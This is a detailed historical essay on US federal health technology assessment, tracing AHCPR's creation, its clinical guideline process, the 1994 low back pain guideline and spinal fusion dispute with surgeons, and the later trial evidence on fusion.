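During the conference on the renewal, the claim that this advice saved Medicare far more than it cost softened the opposition of Hatch and his staff and encouraged House Democrats to hold out. Blumenthal notes that senior health department officials had also devoted time and political capital to the arrangement between the Center and HCFA, which they had not done for the research program. The advice therefore had some support inside the government, but not enough to save the Center.

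The department moved the job to the Office of Health Technology Assessment, a less visible unit inside the older National Center for Health Services Research. According to Blumenthal, the office had a much smaller budget and a slightly larger but relatively inexperienced staff. HCFA sent it questions, and the two staffs set the scope of each study together. The 1981 law barred the parent center from using its general research grants for clinical research designed mainly to test whether a treatment worked, so when the office reported that a treatment was unproven, the center could not readily pay for a trial of it.

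### New payment rules and old objections

In 1983 Congress changed how Medicare paid hospitals, which made technology assessment harder to avoid. Medicare had been reimbursing hospitals for their costs, but now it began paying a price set in advance for each of about 470 groups of diagnoses. Suppose the price for an operation is $6,000, and a new implant adds $1,500 to the hospital's costs. Under the old system, Medicare would have covered its share of the extra cost. Under the new one, the hospital loses $1,500 each time it uses the implant, unless Medicare raises the price or creates a separate group for it. Manufacturers now had to worry about how much Medicare would pay as well as whether it would pay.

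The same law created the Prospective Payment Assessment Commission to advise on these prices. The director of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment chose its members, 15 at first, to represent a range of interests in health care. The commission recommended rate changes to the health department each year and reported separately to Congress on what the department had done. It did not make coverage decisions. The department could reject its recommendations and often did, according to Foote's later book.

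Congressional staff had also quietly secured the commission authority to pay for its own research, including clinical trials. Blumenthal warned that this power might be lost, as the National Center's research program had been, because Congress still had to appropriate the money each year and the work overlapped with NIH's. As of Foote's 1987 article, the commission had not used its authority to collect original data through trials. However, it was politically safer than the National Center had been, because it belonged to the legislative branch, where a hostile administration had less control over it, and because doctors, hospitals and manufacturers could see that Medicare would set prices with or without their cooperation.

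In 1984 Congress restored more of what it had given up in 1981. A new law gave the coverage office a firm legal basis and allowed it to consider cost-effectiveness "as appropriate" in its recommendations. The law also authorized research on technology assessment and set up an advisory council much like the old one. Perry thought his Center had been "reincarnated" "to a certain extent". By his figures, the surviving research center spent less than $4.5 million on technology assessment in fiscal year 1984, which may still have been more than the National Center's yearly average. But the new arrangement lacked the old power to set research priorities.

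The 1984 law also offered up to $500,000 in federal money for a council on health care technology at the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academy of Sciences, if private donors gave twice as much. Blumenthal had doubted that private groups would put up substantial sums for new research on treatments, because they had shown little interest before. By 1986 the council had raised money from professional organizations, manufacturers and insurers, and Foote concluded that Blumenthal's prediction was wrong. That isn't quite fair to Blumenthal, because the donors were paying for a private body on which their own sectors had seats, which is much more attractive than an independent federal office that might rule against them.

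Doctors and manufacturers had come to accept some federal assessment, but they still had objections. When HCFA proposed in 1989 to consider cost-effectiveness in deciding what Medicare would cover, both the AMA and HIMA opposed it. The AMA argued that HCFA had no legal authority to do so, that cost-effectiveness calculations were inherently subjective, and that comparing technologies this way amounted to practicing medicine. HIMA said cost should influence how much Medicare paid for a device but never the decision to cover it, and warned that the proposal would be a major barrier to new products. That same year, Congress turned the research center that housed the coverage office into AHCPR and gave it far more money and the new task of helping doctors choose treatments.

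## How did AHCPR make its guidelines, and were they useful?

For each guideline, AHCPR's staff chose a topic, recruited a panel of clinicians and patients to write it, paid for a review of the evidence, and published whatever the panel decided. Outsiders who looked at the method mostly admired it, but they were less keen on the guidelines, which were long and often vague. In 1995 nobody could say with much confidence how far the guidelines had changed what doctors did.

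### An agency inside a budget bill

The case for a new agency rested largely on the work of John Wennberg, a physician at Dartmouth who found that doctors in different places treated similar patients very differently. Some surgeons operated early on enlarged prostates because they believed this prevented worse trouble later, but Wennberg's group showed that the belief was unfounded, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Patient Outcomes Research Teams (PORTS)* (1991).

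Such research appealed to members of Congress who worried about Medicare's costs. If it identified operations that did no good, dropping them would benefit both patients and taxpayers. However, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Identifying Health Technologies That Work* (1994) later pointed out that if surgeons in one county operate twice as often as surgeons in the next, the difference alone does not show which county's rate is right.

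Researchers who studied health care also wanted a better agency to support their field, because they thought the National Center for Health Services Research was badly placed in the office of the Assistant Secretary for Health and poor at securing funding. *Are Appropriators Actually Authorizers in Sheep's Clothing?* (Ginieczki 2010), a dissertation by the agency's longtime liaison to Congress, repeats one lobbyist's complaint that such research was "as difficult to sell as a dead fish wrapped in newspaper". Congressional staff put the word "policy" in the new agency's name to signal that it would do more than research.

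Bradford Gray, a sociologist at Yale, wrote the main history of the law that created AHCPR (1992). Negotiators from both parties put the agency into the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1989, which linked it to a bitter argument over how Medicare should pay doctors. Gray writes that this link nearly prevented the agency's creation. Few members of Congress objected to AHCPR itself, but it could have been rejected along with the payment plan.

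A later history, Gray and colleagues' *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003), finds that Congress created the agency with little opposition. Ginieczki quotes its observation that the payment fight, which had much higher stakes, also gave the agency's sponsors political cover. Both accounts can be true. But an agency created with little notice starts with few members of Congress who have fought for it.

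The budget act became Public Law 101-239 on December 19, 1989. At first, the new agency avoided the National Center's money troubles. For fiscal year 1990, the law authorized $50 million for research on the results of treatments, $35 million for the agency's other work, and part of a fund for evaluating health programs. AHCPR received about $100 million.

Congress had also planned for Medicare's trust funds to pay for about two-thirds of the research on the outcomes of treatment. In fiscal year 1995 the trust funds provided only $5.8 million of the agency's $163 million. Another $139 million came from the agency's annual appropriation, the same kind of funding that Congress had denied the National Center in 1981.

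### Why no official could change a guideline

In 1981 Congress took away the National Center's power to develop "norms" for medical practice. In 1989 it gave AHCPR the similar-sounding job of arranging for guidelines, standards of quality and criteria for reviewing doctors' work. But this time the law's sponsors made sure that federal officials would not decide what the guidelines recommended.

*Sofamor Danek Group, Incorporated, Appellant, v. Clifton R. Gaus* (Rogers, 1995), an appeals court opinion in a lawsuit over the back pain panel, explains that AHCPR chose the condition and the panel decided what the guideline would cover and recommend. Nobody at AHCPR or elsewhere in the health department could modify or reject the text. The sections of the law on guidelines do not state this ban explicitly, but the House committee's report on the bill does, citing "a broad consensus that the Federal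 government should not develop these guidelines".

The law directed the head of AHCPR's guideline office to "arrange for" guidelines. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines* (1990) reports that Peter Budetti, who was closely involved in the legislation, said this phrase was deliberate and that guidelines were "not to be federal creations". The House committee still wanted a federal official to be accountable for the process.

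The safeguard partly met the American Medical Association's old objection, since practicing doctors now sat on the panels and no bureaucrat could overrule them. It also prevented a health secretary from changing the text to save money or please a manufacturer. But it meant AHCPR had to defend guidelines that it could not soften or correct.

The safeguard left open what Medicare might do with a finished guideline. The 1989 law required the health secretary to "provide for the use of" the first guidelines in improving care under Medicare. It also called for versions that reviewers could use to judge whether care was appropriate. Rogers found that the back pain panel existed to advise doctors, and that the law did not require HCFA to consider its guideline when setting payment policy. But HCFA was free to consult it, so surgeons had some reason to expect a guideline to affect payment.

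### From topic to publication

The law told AHCPR to favor conditions that affected many people and that doctors treated in widely varying ways, and to consult HCFA about Medicare's needs. It also set a deadline of January 1, 1991, for guidelines on at least three conditions. AHCPR published its first three, on pain after surgery, urinary incontinence and the prevention of pressure ulcers (bedsores), between March and May 1992, more than a year late.

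Once AHCPR had a topic, it publicly invited nominations for the panel and consulted medical societies and other interested groups. Each panel had to include doctors from the relevant specialties and at least two people who did not earn their living by treating the condition. Panels usually had 15 to 20 members, according to *Practice Guidelines* (Jaggar, 1995), testimony to Congress from its auditing arm, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

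The panel on low back problems had 23 members, including orthopedists, osteopaths, a radiologist, a chiropractor, nurses, a physical therapist and a patient. Most medical societies wrote their guidelines with panels made up only of doctors in their own specialty. A mixed panel is less likely to protect one specialty's income, but its members may know less about the operation under review.

The back panel worked slowly. AHCPR gave notice of the panel in March 1991 and of a public meeting in July 1992, where anyone could present information in writing or in person. Sofamor Danek, a maker of devices for back surgery that later sued over the panel, declined an invitation to contribute. The guideline came out in December 1994.

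The panel on early HIV infection had to assess about 36,000 references. The National Academies Press' *Evolution in Procedures and Methods for Developing Practice Guidelines* reports that the early evidence reviews took up to nine months and cost between $22,000 and $235,000. Tight deadlines led some panels to overspend by hiring overqualified people to read articles and sending papers by overnight mail. One panel chair complained in 1990, "You didn't tell me I'd spend all my time plowing up snakes." Chairing a panel took at least a quarter of a person's working time.

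The panels generally gave more weight to randomized trials than to case reports or expert opinion. But the Office of Technology Assessment found that AHCPR panels used different systems to grade evidence, so readers could not easily compare the strength of recommendations across guidelines. The cataract panel was unusually careful in that it had several people rate each article and checked whether their ratings agreed.

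Where studies were missing or weak, the panel members used their own judgment. Some organizations had formal methods for combining experts' judgments. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Of the guideline programs that the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed, only two private ones used formal group methods. AHCPR's panels relied on ordinary discussion, in which one or two confident people can persuade the rest, especially when there is little evidence to check their claims against.

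AHCPR published each guideline in a full version, a short version for clinicians and a guide for patients. By mid-1995 it had distributed more than 15 million copies.

### The research teams were separate

In public debate about AHCPR, people often confused its guideline panels with its Patient Outcomes Research Teams (PORTs), groups of researchers, mostly at universities, that each studied the results of treatments for one condition. All but one of the first 11 teams began with a proposal from the researchers themselves, which other scientists reviewed before the government funded it. Ten of the 11 received about $900,000 to $1.1 million each in their first year.

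Each PORT reviewed the existing research, analyzed how treatments and their results varied, spread its findings among doctors, and measured whether doctors changed their practice. A guideline panel did no new research and disbanded after finishing its document. In fiscal year 1990, AHCPR planned to spend about $2 million on its guideline office, compared with $38 million for the wider program that included the PORTs.

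The confusion was understandable, because AHCPR had both a PORT and a guideline panel for back pain, for cataracts and for prostate disease, and expected the panels to use the PORTs' findings. But the panels did not always accept this kind of research. Wennberg's prostate PORT used insurance claims to estimate how many men died after surgery or needed another operation. The prostate guideline panel refused to rely on claims data about the risks of the most common operation, because it thought the data were probably biased. The cataract panel used claims data, which suggested that some patients faced a higher risk of a detached retina.

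Claims data are cheap and cover huge numbers of ordinary patients, many of whom would never qualify for a trial. But claims usually contain little information about how sick a patient was beforehand. If surgeons choose the gentler of two operations for their frailest patients, more of those patients may die, making that operation look more dangerous than it is. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning the operation by chance. The claims also came largely from Medicare, and AHCPR later acknowledged that the PORTs' findings could not establish when people under 65 should have a knee replacement or cataract surgery.

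The Institute of Medicine predicted in 1991 that PORT findings would influence medical practice more directly than an ordinary trial would, because guideline panels would use them. It thought the findings would probably also affect what Medicare and private insurers paid for.

### What the General Accounting Office found

Jaggar testified on July 25, 1995, while Congress was deciding whether to keep funding AHCPR. Her staff had read several outside studies and interviewed doctors' organizations, researchers and managed care companies, which are insurers that control which services patients use. This was a reasonable way to collect complaints and praise, but it could not measure how many doctors followed the guidelines.

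AHCPR had published 16 guidelines by then and had six more under way. Each had taken between 18 and 42 months. The agency spent an estimated $6 million a year on the work. Jaggar gives this as 3 percent of the agency's budget, but it is closer to 4 percent of the $163 million total. If AHCPR never spent more than that in any year, the 22 guidelines had cost less than $1.5 million each on average. The true cost was somewhat higher, because other parts of the agency's budget also supported the program.

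Jaggar found wide support for the method. Users praised the thorough evidence reviews, the balanced panels and the attention to patients. Few private organizations could afford reviews on that scale. Some health plans distrusted guidelines from medical societies because of possible conflicts of interest. But a survey of internists suggested that doctors had more confidence in guidelines from their own professional organization. The features that made AHCPR's guidelines credible to health plans may therefore have made them less persuasive to doctors.

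The documents themselves got a worse reception. One doctor said it took about five hours to read a full guideline and that the short version was unclear on its own. The guideline on ear infections recommended tubes for children who had had fluid in both ears for "a total of 4 to 6 months", which could mean one continuous spell or several shorter ones added together.

The depression guideline was 327 pages long, compared with 44 for one from a large health maintenance organization. But Jaggar took that comparison from an article on how Kaiser Permanente's Northwest region adopted AHCPR's depression guideline, so the shorter document may well have been a local version of the longer one. Medical directors at health plans also told her staff that their guideline committees regularly used AHCPR's guidelines. The long versions were more useful to other guideline writers than their reputation among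 busy doctors suggests.

Managed care companies wanted to know what each treatment cost, but the guidelines generally did not include this information. Congress had told AHCPR in 1992 to consider costs in its guidelines, and in 1995 the agency was still planning to improve how it did this. Adding costs would have made the guidelines more useful to insurers, but also made them look more like a tool for refusing payment.

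Primary care doctors told Jaggar's staff that the earliest guidelines were not widely used. She thought this might change as the guidelines became better known. AHCPR had only recently begun to collect information from users, so it could say little in response. The 1989 law had required a report by January 1993 on the first guidelines' effects on cost and quality, but the Institute of Medicine had called an adequate evaluation by that date virtually impossible.

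Jaggar called the evidence of benefits "anecdotal". Five hospitals reported a 75 percent fall in prostate surgery and savings of more than $1.3 million after an organization taught doctors and patients about the alternatives in the guideline. A California hospital reported saving $240,000 in six months by preventing pressure ulcers. A Tennessee nursing home reported that the number of residents with pressure ulcers fell from 14 to 5 within a year.

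These reports are encouraging, but they came from places that had chosen to use the guidelines, and hospitals with disappointing results had less reason to report them. Jaggar gave no figures for similar hospitals that did not use the guidelines. New drugs for enlarged prostates were also under study in the early 1990s, so surgery might have declined anyway. Still, the program cost so little that even small benefits would have justified it. If the five hospitals' savings were real, they alone covered more than a fifth of a year's spending on guidelines.

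A useful guideline could also raise costs. North Carolina spent more after it adopted AHCPR's recommendation to test all newborns for sickle cell disease, a serious inherited blood disorder. The guideline still served AHCPR's purpose, which was to improve care, but the added spending was awkward for anyone who had promised Congress savings.

Jaggar reported that AHCPR planned to choose narrower topics, write shorter guidelines and set up standing panels so that members would not have to learn the job anew each time. These were sensible responses to the complaints, but the agency ended the program in 1996.

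### The eye surgeons' complaint

In February 1993, AHCPR published a guideline on cataracts. It recommended that surgeons decide whether to operate based on how badly a patient's sight was impaired, not merely on whether a cataract was present. Some eye surgeons disagreed. The same year, three ophthalmology organizations attacked a large study by the cataract PORT, which was led by a researcher at Johns Hopkins University. AHCPR had paid for both the guideline and the study, but they were separate projects.

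The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record* reprints Gray and colleagues' account of this dispute. The attack on the PORT never spread to the agency, and it ended when the surgeons found that the PORT's data could help them. Ophthalmologists used the data to discredit a GAO study that had alleged widespread inappropriate cataract surgery. The data also led Milliman and Robertson, a consulting firm, to withdraw a guideline that some insurers had cited in refusing to pay for surgery.

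The surgeons had a practical reason to stop fighting, because private firms were already writing guidelines for insurers and AHCPR's research gave doctors evidence to use against them. AHCPR was also partly lucky, since the PORT's data supported the surgeons on a question that affected their income. It could not count on that with every specialty, and the surgeons who performed spinal fusions were much less happy with its work on back pain.

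## Was AHCPR right about back surgery?

AHCPR's researchers were right that nobody had shown which patients with ordinary worn discs do better after a spinal fusion, an operation that joins two or more vertebrae, often with metal screws. Later randomized trials found that fusion helps such patients little or no more than intensive rehabilitation does. The surgeons were right that weak evidence for an operation doesn't prove it useless, and that insurers might act as if it did. But much of the fight was over a guideline that hardly dealt with the patients who usually have fusions.

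### The review of fusion studies

Richard Deyo, an internist at the University of Washington, led the back pain PORT. Its review of fusion research appeared in the medical journal JAMA in 1992, and *Meta-analysis of the results of lumbar spine fusion* (Turner, Herron and Deyo, 1993) summarized and updated it. The team searched for articles published from 1966 to April 1991 and asked six spine surgeons for more. Of 472 articles, only 47 followed at least 30 adults for at least a year after a fusion and gave some description of the patients before surgery. The team left out fusions for severe deformities, a less disputed reason to operate.

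None of the 47 studies was a randomized trial. On average, 68 percent of patients had a satisfactory result, but the figure ranged from 16 to 95 percent. The four studies that clearly tracked patients forward from their operations averaged 54 percent, while 18 that looked back at old cases averaged 73 percent. Only seven studies clearly had someone other than the operating surgeon judge the results.

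A success rate cannot show whether fusion works, because some patients would have improved without it. Four studies compared herniated-disc operations with and without fusion, and three found no advantage in adding it. The fourth compared two groups that differed from the start. The team found no comparative studies of patients with worn discs that had not herniated.

Complications were common. The bones failed to join in 14 percent of patients, about 9 percent had lasting pain where the surgeon had taken bone for the graft, and about 3 percent had a nerve injury. Metal hardware made little difference to how patients felt. In the studies that always used it, 71 percent of patients had satisfactory results, compared with 67 percent in those that never did.

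In one newer study, patients who had a fusion did much better than those who did not. All the patients had a narrowed spinal canal and degenerative spondylolisthesis, in which a worn joint lets one vertebra slip over the next. Surgeons removed bone to free pinched nerves (decompression) in every patient, and also performed a fusion in every second patient. Results were good or excellent in 96 percent of the fusion group and 44 percent of the others. Turner and colleagues reported these results but warned that the two groups might not have been alike.

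They concluded that the reasons for doing fusions were "not scientifically established" and called for randomized trials. The history reprinted in The New Republic says the PORT found "no evidence to support spinal fusion surgery". That is too strong, because the PORT found a lot of poor evidence and one encouraging result for a particular group of patients.

### Guideline No. 14

AHCPR's *Acute Lower Back Problems in Adults* (1994), the fourteenth guideline in its series, advised primary care clinicians on adults in the first three months of a back problem. Staff members read 10,317 abstracts for the 23-member panel and retrieved 3,918 full articles. The panel preferred randomized trials that measured things patients care about, such as pain and the ability to work, and it graded the evidence behind each statement:

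- A: several relevant, high-quality studies
- B: one such study, or several adequate ones
- C: at least one adequate study of patients with low back pain
- D: the panel's own reading of weaker information

According to the full list in Dynamic Chiropractic's *Federal Low Back Pain Guidelines Released*, no statement received an A, and most received a C or a D.

The panel told clinicians to look first for signs of a fracture, tumor, infection or serious nerve damage. If they found none, they were not to order routine scans in the first month. One reason was a study of 67 people who had never had back trouble. Radiologists saw herniated discs in about a fifth of those under 60 and more than a third of the rest, so a scan can easily show a damaged disc that is unrelated to the patient's pain.

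For pain relief, the panel recommended acetaminophen or anti-inflammatory drugs such as aspirin. It thought opioids worked no better than these and should be used briefly if at all. It gave a B to spinal manipulation, the main treatment chiropractors offer, for patients in the first month of symptoms who had no sign of a pinched nerve. The panel advised against more than four days of bed rest.

The guideline supported some surgery. It gave a B to discectomy, the removal of part of a herniated disc, for selected patients with severe leg pain from a pinched nerve. In the only trial that compared this operation with nonsurgical care, 126 patients with a definite herniation were randomly assigned to one or the other. After a year, 90 percent of the surgical group had good or fair results, against 61 percent of the others. After four years, the figures were 89 and 86 percent. The operation seemed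 to bring faster relief without changing most patients' eventual outcome, and the panel wanted patients' preferences to weigh heavily in the choice.

The guideline made two statements on fusion, both graded C. The first advised against it in the first three months unless the patient had a fracture, a dislocation, or complications of a tumor or infection. The second recommended considering fusion after a decompression if degenerative spondylolisthesis had left the vertebrae moving too much, although the guideline became notorious for opposing fusion.

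### Acute and chronic pain

Surgeons mostly fuse spines for pain that has lasted much longer than three months. Specialists in a 2004 discussion in Healio, a medical news outlet, estimated that about 75 percent of fusions were for ordinary degenerative changes. The AHCPR panel left chronic problems out of its guideline because their treatment "may be quite different". People disabled by chronic back problems made up fewer than 5 percent of those with back trouble but accounted for up to 60 percent of its cost to society.

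This weakens the surgeons' claim that the guideline threatened their work. An insurer that followed it exactly would have refused very few fusions, because surgeons rarely fuse a spine for recent, uncomplicated back pain. Insurers could have seriously reduced surgeons' work only by applying the guideline to patients it excluded, or by relying on the PORT's review, which did cover long-lasting pain.

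It also means that the agency's defenders cannot describe the guideline as a federal finding that most fusions were unnecessary. Deyo, who sat on the panel, described its conclusion more modestly in a talk reported in Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Low Back Guideline is Obsolete, Says Richard Deyo, MD*, saying that fusion "has little place in the management of acute back pain". Few surgeons could have disputed that on scientific grounds.

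### The surgeons' objections

The North American Spine Society (NASS), the main professional society of spine surgeons, set up a committee to answer the PORT. In a 1994 letter in the journal *Spine*, the committee criticized the review's methods and warned that payers or regulators might use its conclusions to limit fusions. It also accused AHCPR of wasting taxpayers' money on the study. In January 1995 NASS turned to the guideline, complaining that "selection bias has been guaranteed to such a high degree" that the document was political. Dynamic Chiropractic's *North American Spine Society* (1995) reports that NASS also objected to the panel's reliance on randomized trials. (*Dynamic Chiropractic* is a chiropractors' newspaper, and its readers gained from the guideline.)

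One serious scientific objection is that an average can hide a group of patients whom an operation helps a great deal. The PORT combined 25 years of studies covering different conditions and surgical techniques, and the 96 percent success rate in spondylolisthesis suggests that careful selection of patients might matter a lot. But the PORT compared diagnoses and techniques and found no significant differences in outcomes. The studies also described their patients too poorly for anyone to use them to identify who would benefit. Only 12 of the 47 reported how long patients had been in pain on average.

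The case against insisting on randomized trials is stronger. In *CMS query into the efficacy of spinal surgery*, written for the Scoliosis Research Society around 2004, the surgeon David Polly pointed out that nobody had compared hip replacement with nonsurgical treatment in a randomized trial either, and no one was proposing that Medicare stop paying for it. He also asked whether surgeons could ethically assign patients at random to nonsurgical care that had usually already failed them. And he cited trials of different kinds of fusion in which patients in every group improved greatly, even though chronic back pain tends to get worse over time.

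The comparison with hip replacement gives only limited support to fusion. An X-ray of a ruined hip usually explains the patient's pain, whereas the AHCPR panel estimated that doctors could give a definite diagnosis to only about 15 percent of back patients. Hip replacement also works fairly consistently, while success rates for fusion ranged from 16 to 95 percent. Frydendal and colleagues finally tested hip replacement in a randomized trial in Denmark, published in 2024, and surgery beat strength training by a wide margin. In trials that compare one type of fusion with another, patients in both groups can improve for reasons unrelated to joining their vertebrae.

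Some surgeons shared the PORT's doubts. In *Controversies in Management*, published in the *British Medical Journal*, the orthopedic surgeon Wilson-MacDonald (1996) called the case for fusion unproved.

### Who sat on the panel

Surgeons also complained that there were too few of them on the guideline panel. Deyo counts four among the 23 members in *Hope or Hype*, a later set of lecture slides. The guideline lists six members with a surgical specialty, three in orthopedics and three in neurosurgery. The counts may differ because one neurosurgeon ran a rehabilitation center and another retired in 1993. The chair, Stanley Bigos, was an orthopedic surgeon.

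The panel's biographies, reprinted in *Dolor de espalda* by Bigos, Bowyer and colleagues, show that NASS had links to the guideline process. One panel member, the neurologist and chiropractor Scott Haldeman, was a past president of the society. Another, James Weinstein, edited *Spine*. Arthur White spoke for NASS at the panel's public hearing in September 1992, according to Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Panel Holds Public Low Back Pain Hearing*. Neil Kahanovitz, the surgeon who later led the lobbying against AHCPR, also spoke there, but for his own clinic. White and Kahanovitz both reviewed a draft of the guideline.

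Six surgeons on a panel of 23 seems plenty for advice on the first three months of back pain, when most patients never need to see a surgeon, but a guideline on fusion for chronic pain would have needed more.

A better complaint available to the surgeons was that the panel was not a fully independent check on the PORT's work. Deyo, a panel member, led the PORT, and another member, the orthopedic surgeon Robert Keller, was one of its investigators.

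### The fear of insurers

Most patients who had fusions for back pain were too young for Medicare, but Polly explained that surgeons still worried a great deal about it because private insurers nearly always copied its coverage decisions.

Medicare took an interest later. In November 2006 a Duke University group drafted an assessment for AHRQ, *Spinal Fusion for Treatment of Degenerative Disease Affecting the Lumbar Spine* (McCrory, Turner and colleagues, 2006). Medicare's outside advisers also met to discuss fusion. In a transcript from CMS, the successor to HCFA, the official in charge insisted that this was not a national coverage decision and complained, to laughter from the audience, that he had been saying so for three months and nobody believed him.

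Washington State went further. It commissioned its own assessment, the Washington State Health Care Authority's *Spinal Fusion and Discography in Chronic Uncomplicated Lumbar Degenerative Disc Disease* (2007), and in 2016, after a second review, it decided that state health programs would not cover fusion for that condition. The surgeons' fear was therefore reasonable, but it came true there more than 20 years after the guideline, when the state had evidence from randomized trials.

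### What the trials found

Three European trials tested fusion in adults with long-lasting back pain, most of whom had worn discs. The PORT had found no comparative studies of fusion for such patients. Fritzell and colleagues (2001) ran one trial in Sweden, Brox and colleagues (2003) one in Norway, and Fairbank and colleagues (2005) one in Britain. All three used the Oswestry index, which scores disability from 0 (none) to 100 (bedridden). Researchers often treat about 10 points as the smallest change that matters to a patient.

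| Trial | Patients | Treatment without surgery | Average score after fusion | Average score without surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish, 2 years | 294 | Ordinary physical therapy | 47 fell to 36 | 48 fell to 46 |
| Norwegian, 1 year | 64 | Exercise and counseling about pain | 41 fell to 26 | 42 fell to 30 |
| British, 2 years | 349 | Intensive rehabilitation | 47 fell to 34 | 45 fell to 36 |

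The Swedish trial clearly favored fusion. Fusion patients improved by about 9 points more than the comparison group, and 63 percent called themselves better or much better, against 29 percent. But the comparison group got more of the kind of treatment that had already failed them. Most of fusion's advantage disappeared when the alternative was a structured program. The British trial, which *Spinal Fusion for Chronic Low Back Pain* also describes, found a difference of about 4 points, which was barely statistically significant. The Norwegian difference was about 2 points and could easily have been chance.

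None of these trials used a sham operation, so patients knew which treatment they had received, and this probably made surgery look better than it was. But 28 percent of the British rehabilitation group had surgery within two years, which would have hidden some of the benefit if fusion worked. Mannion and colleagues (2013) traced patients from the British trial and two Norwegian ones about 11 years later. The groups differed by less than one point, though the researchers reached only a little over half of the original patients.

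In 2016 England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence told doctors not to offer fusion for low back pain outside a randomized trial. The PORT's doubts have therefore held up well for worn discs. A patient who cannot get a good rehabilitation program might still reasonably prefer the operation, since the Swedish results come closest to that patient's situation.

### Slipped vertebrae

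The evidence on spondylolisthesis was less expected. Weinstein, the former panel member, led the Spine Patient Outcomes Research Trial (SPORT), a group of large NIH-funded American studies. (SPORT also had separate trials for herniated discs and narrowed spinal canals, although Washington Monthly described it in 2007 as covering only spondylolisthesis.) In the spondylolisthesis study, 304 patients agreed to be randomly assigned to surgery, which usually included a fusion, or nonsurgical care. About 40 percent of each group then switched to the other treatment. The researchers found no significant difference at two years between the groups as originally assigned. When they compared patients by the treatment they actually had, those who had surgery did better by nearly 17 points on the Oswestry index.

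The difference is large, but patients who choose surgery may differ from those who avoid it, and the second comparison no longer has randomization to guard against this. It also doesn't show whether the fusion helped or whether decompression alone would have been enough.

Three later trials tested that directly:

- Försth and colleagues (2016), in Sweden, studied 247 patients with narrowed spinal canals, just over half of whom also had spondylolisthesis. After two years, the average disability score was 27 with fusion and 24 without it, a difference that could have been chance.
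- Ghogawala and colleagues (2016), in the United States, studied 66 patients with spondylolisthesis. The fusion group gained about 6 points more on a scale of physical health, and fewer of its members needed another operation (14 percent against 34 percent).
- Austevoll and colleagues (2021), in Norway, studied 267 patients with spondylolisthesis. Disability fell by at least 30 percent in 73 percent of the fusion group and 71 percent of those who had only a decompression.

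The two larger trials suggest that adding a fusion usually does little for these patients. Neither showed anything close to the 96 to 44 percent advantage in the early study that had impressed both the PORT and the guideline panel. AHCPR's panel may therefore have overrated fusion in the one case where it favored the operation. But the panel meant its advice for patients whose vertebrae moved too much, and the American trial excluded patients whose spines were clearly unstable.

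Researchers still know little about the hardware's benefits and risks. Polly acknowledged that the Swedish trial of 2001 had found no significant extra benefit from pedicle screws, which anchor metal rods or plates to the vertebrae. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Comparing fusion and complication rates after instrumented versus uninstrumented fusion for lumbar spondylolisthesis*, pooled three randomized trials and counted complications in 7 of 96 patients with hardware and 2 of 83 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but nine complications are too few to show that the two methods are equally safe.

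### How often surgeons did fusions afterwards

Neither the PORT's review nor the guideline stopped the growth of fusion. Among Medicare patients over 65, surgeons did 0.3 lumbar fusions per 1,000 people in 1992 and 1.1 in 2003. *United States trends in lumbar fusion surgery for degenerative conditions* (2005), which used a national sample of hospital records, estimated that the number of these operations rose 113 percent between 1996 and 2001, to more than 122,000 a year. *Spinal Fusion for Chronic Low Back Pain* gives an increase of 336 percent for those five years, which is hard to reconcile with the hospital records. Hip and knee replacements rose only about 15 percent over the same period, so an aging population cannot explain much of the increase in fusions. The growth sped up after the FDA approved a new implant, the fusion cage, in 1996.

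The figures that Shannon Brownlee gave in *Washington Monthly* are also inconsistent. She wrote that spinal fusions rose 127 percent between 1997 and 2006, from "a little more than 100,000" a year to 303,000, but a 127 percent rise to 303,000 would have to start from about 133,000. Rajaee and colleagues (2012) used the national hospital sample to count fusions in all parts of the spine, including the neck, and found an increase of 137 percent, from about 174,000 in 1998 to 413,000 in 2008. Brownlee's percentage is therefore about right for the period, but her starting number is much too low if she meant all spinal fusions.

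Elective lumbar fusions for degenerative conditions kept increasing, from about 123,000 in 2004 to 199,000 in 2015 (Martin and colleagues, 2019). The surgeon Scott Boden pointed out in Healio that nobody knew the right rate. But the growth began well before good trials could justify it, and it continued after the British and Norwegian results had given surgeons reason to be more selective.

The guideline had little effect on primary care doctors, its intended readers. Jackson and Browning, in *Impact of National Low Back Pain Guidelines on Clinical Practice*, compared office visits for back pain in 1991–93 with visits in 1995–97. Doctors prescribed muscle relaxants at 20 percent of visits, down from 29 percent, and acetaminophen at 2 percent, up from almost none. But they ordered X-rays at 19 percent of visits, up from 15 percent, although the panel had advised against routine use. The study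 had no comparison group, so even the modest improvements may have had other causes.

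## How did AHCPR come close to abolition in 1995?

AHCPR published its back pain guideline on December 8, 1994, a month after Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress. By the next summer the House Budget Committee had proposed abolishing the agency, and a back surgeon had organized letters to Congress opposing the agency. Congress kept AHCPR but cut its budget by about a fifth. Opposition from surgeons made abolition more likely, but House Republicans had other reasons for wanting to close AHCPR, including its work on President Bill Clinton's failed plan to reform health care.

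### The screw maker's lawsuit

The first threat to the guideline came in court, before AHCPR published it. On November 1, 1993, lawyers for Sofamor Danek, which made screws and other hardware for spinal fusions, wrote to AHCPR that the back pain panel was subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law meant to limit the number of outside committees advising the government and make them work in public. A committee under the act must file a charter, have a fair balance of views, announce its meetings, open them to the public and keep minutes.

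The panel satisfied only part of this standard. The government's lawyers, Days, Hunger and colleagues, wrote in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* that the panel first met in November 1991 and decided then to cover only the first three months of a back problem. It held its public meeting in September 1992. AHCPR's rules required only one open meeting, so the public could comment only after the members had settled the guideline's scope.

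Jarrett Clinton, who then ran AHCPR, replied that the act did not apply. Sofamor Danek sued on May 24, 1994, asking the court to stop AHCPR from distributing the guideline and other federal agencies from relying on it. (The Clinton in the title of the first ruling is the administrator, not the president.)

The act covers groups that an agency sets up or uses "in the interest of obtaining advice or recommendations" for the federal government. Sofamor Danek argued that the panel was advising the government because HCFA would use the guideline in deciding what Medicare paid for. This argument was reasonable, since the 1989 law required AHCPR to consult HCFA about topics and to address conditions that were expensive for Medicare in some of its first guidelines.

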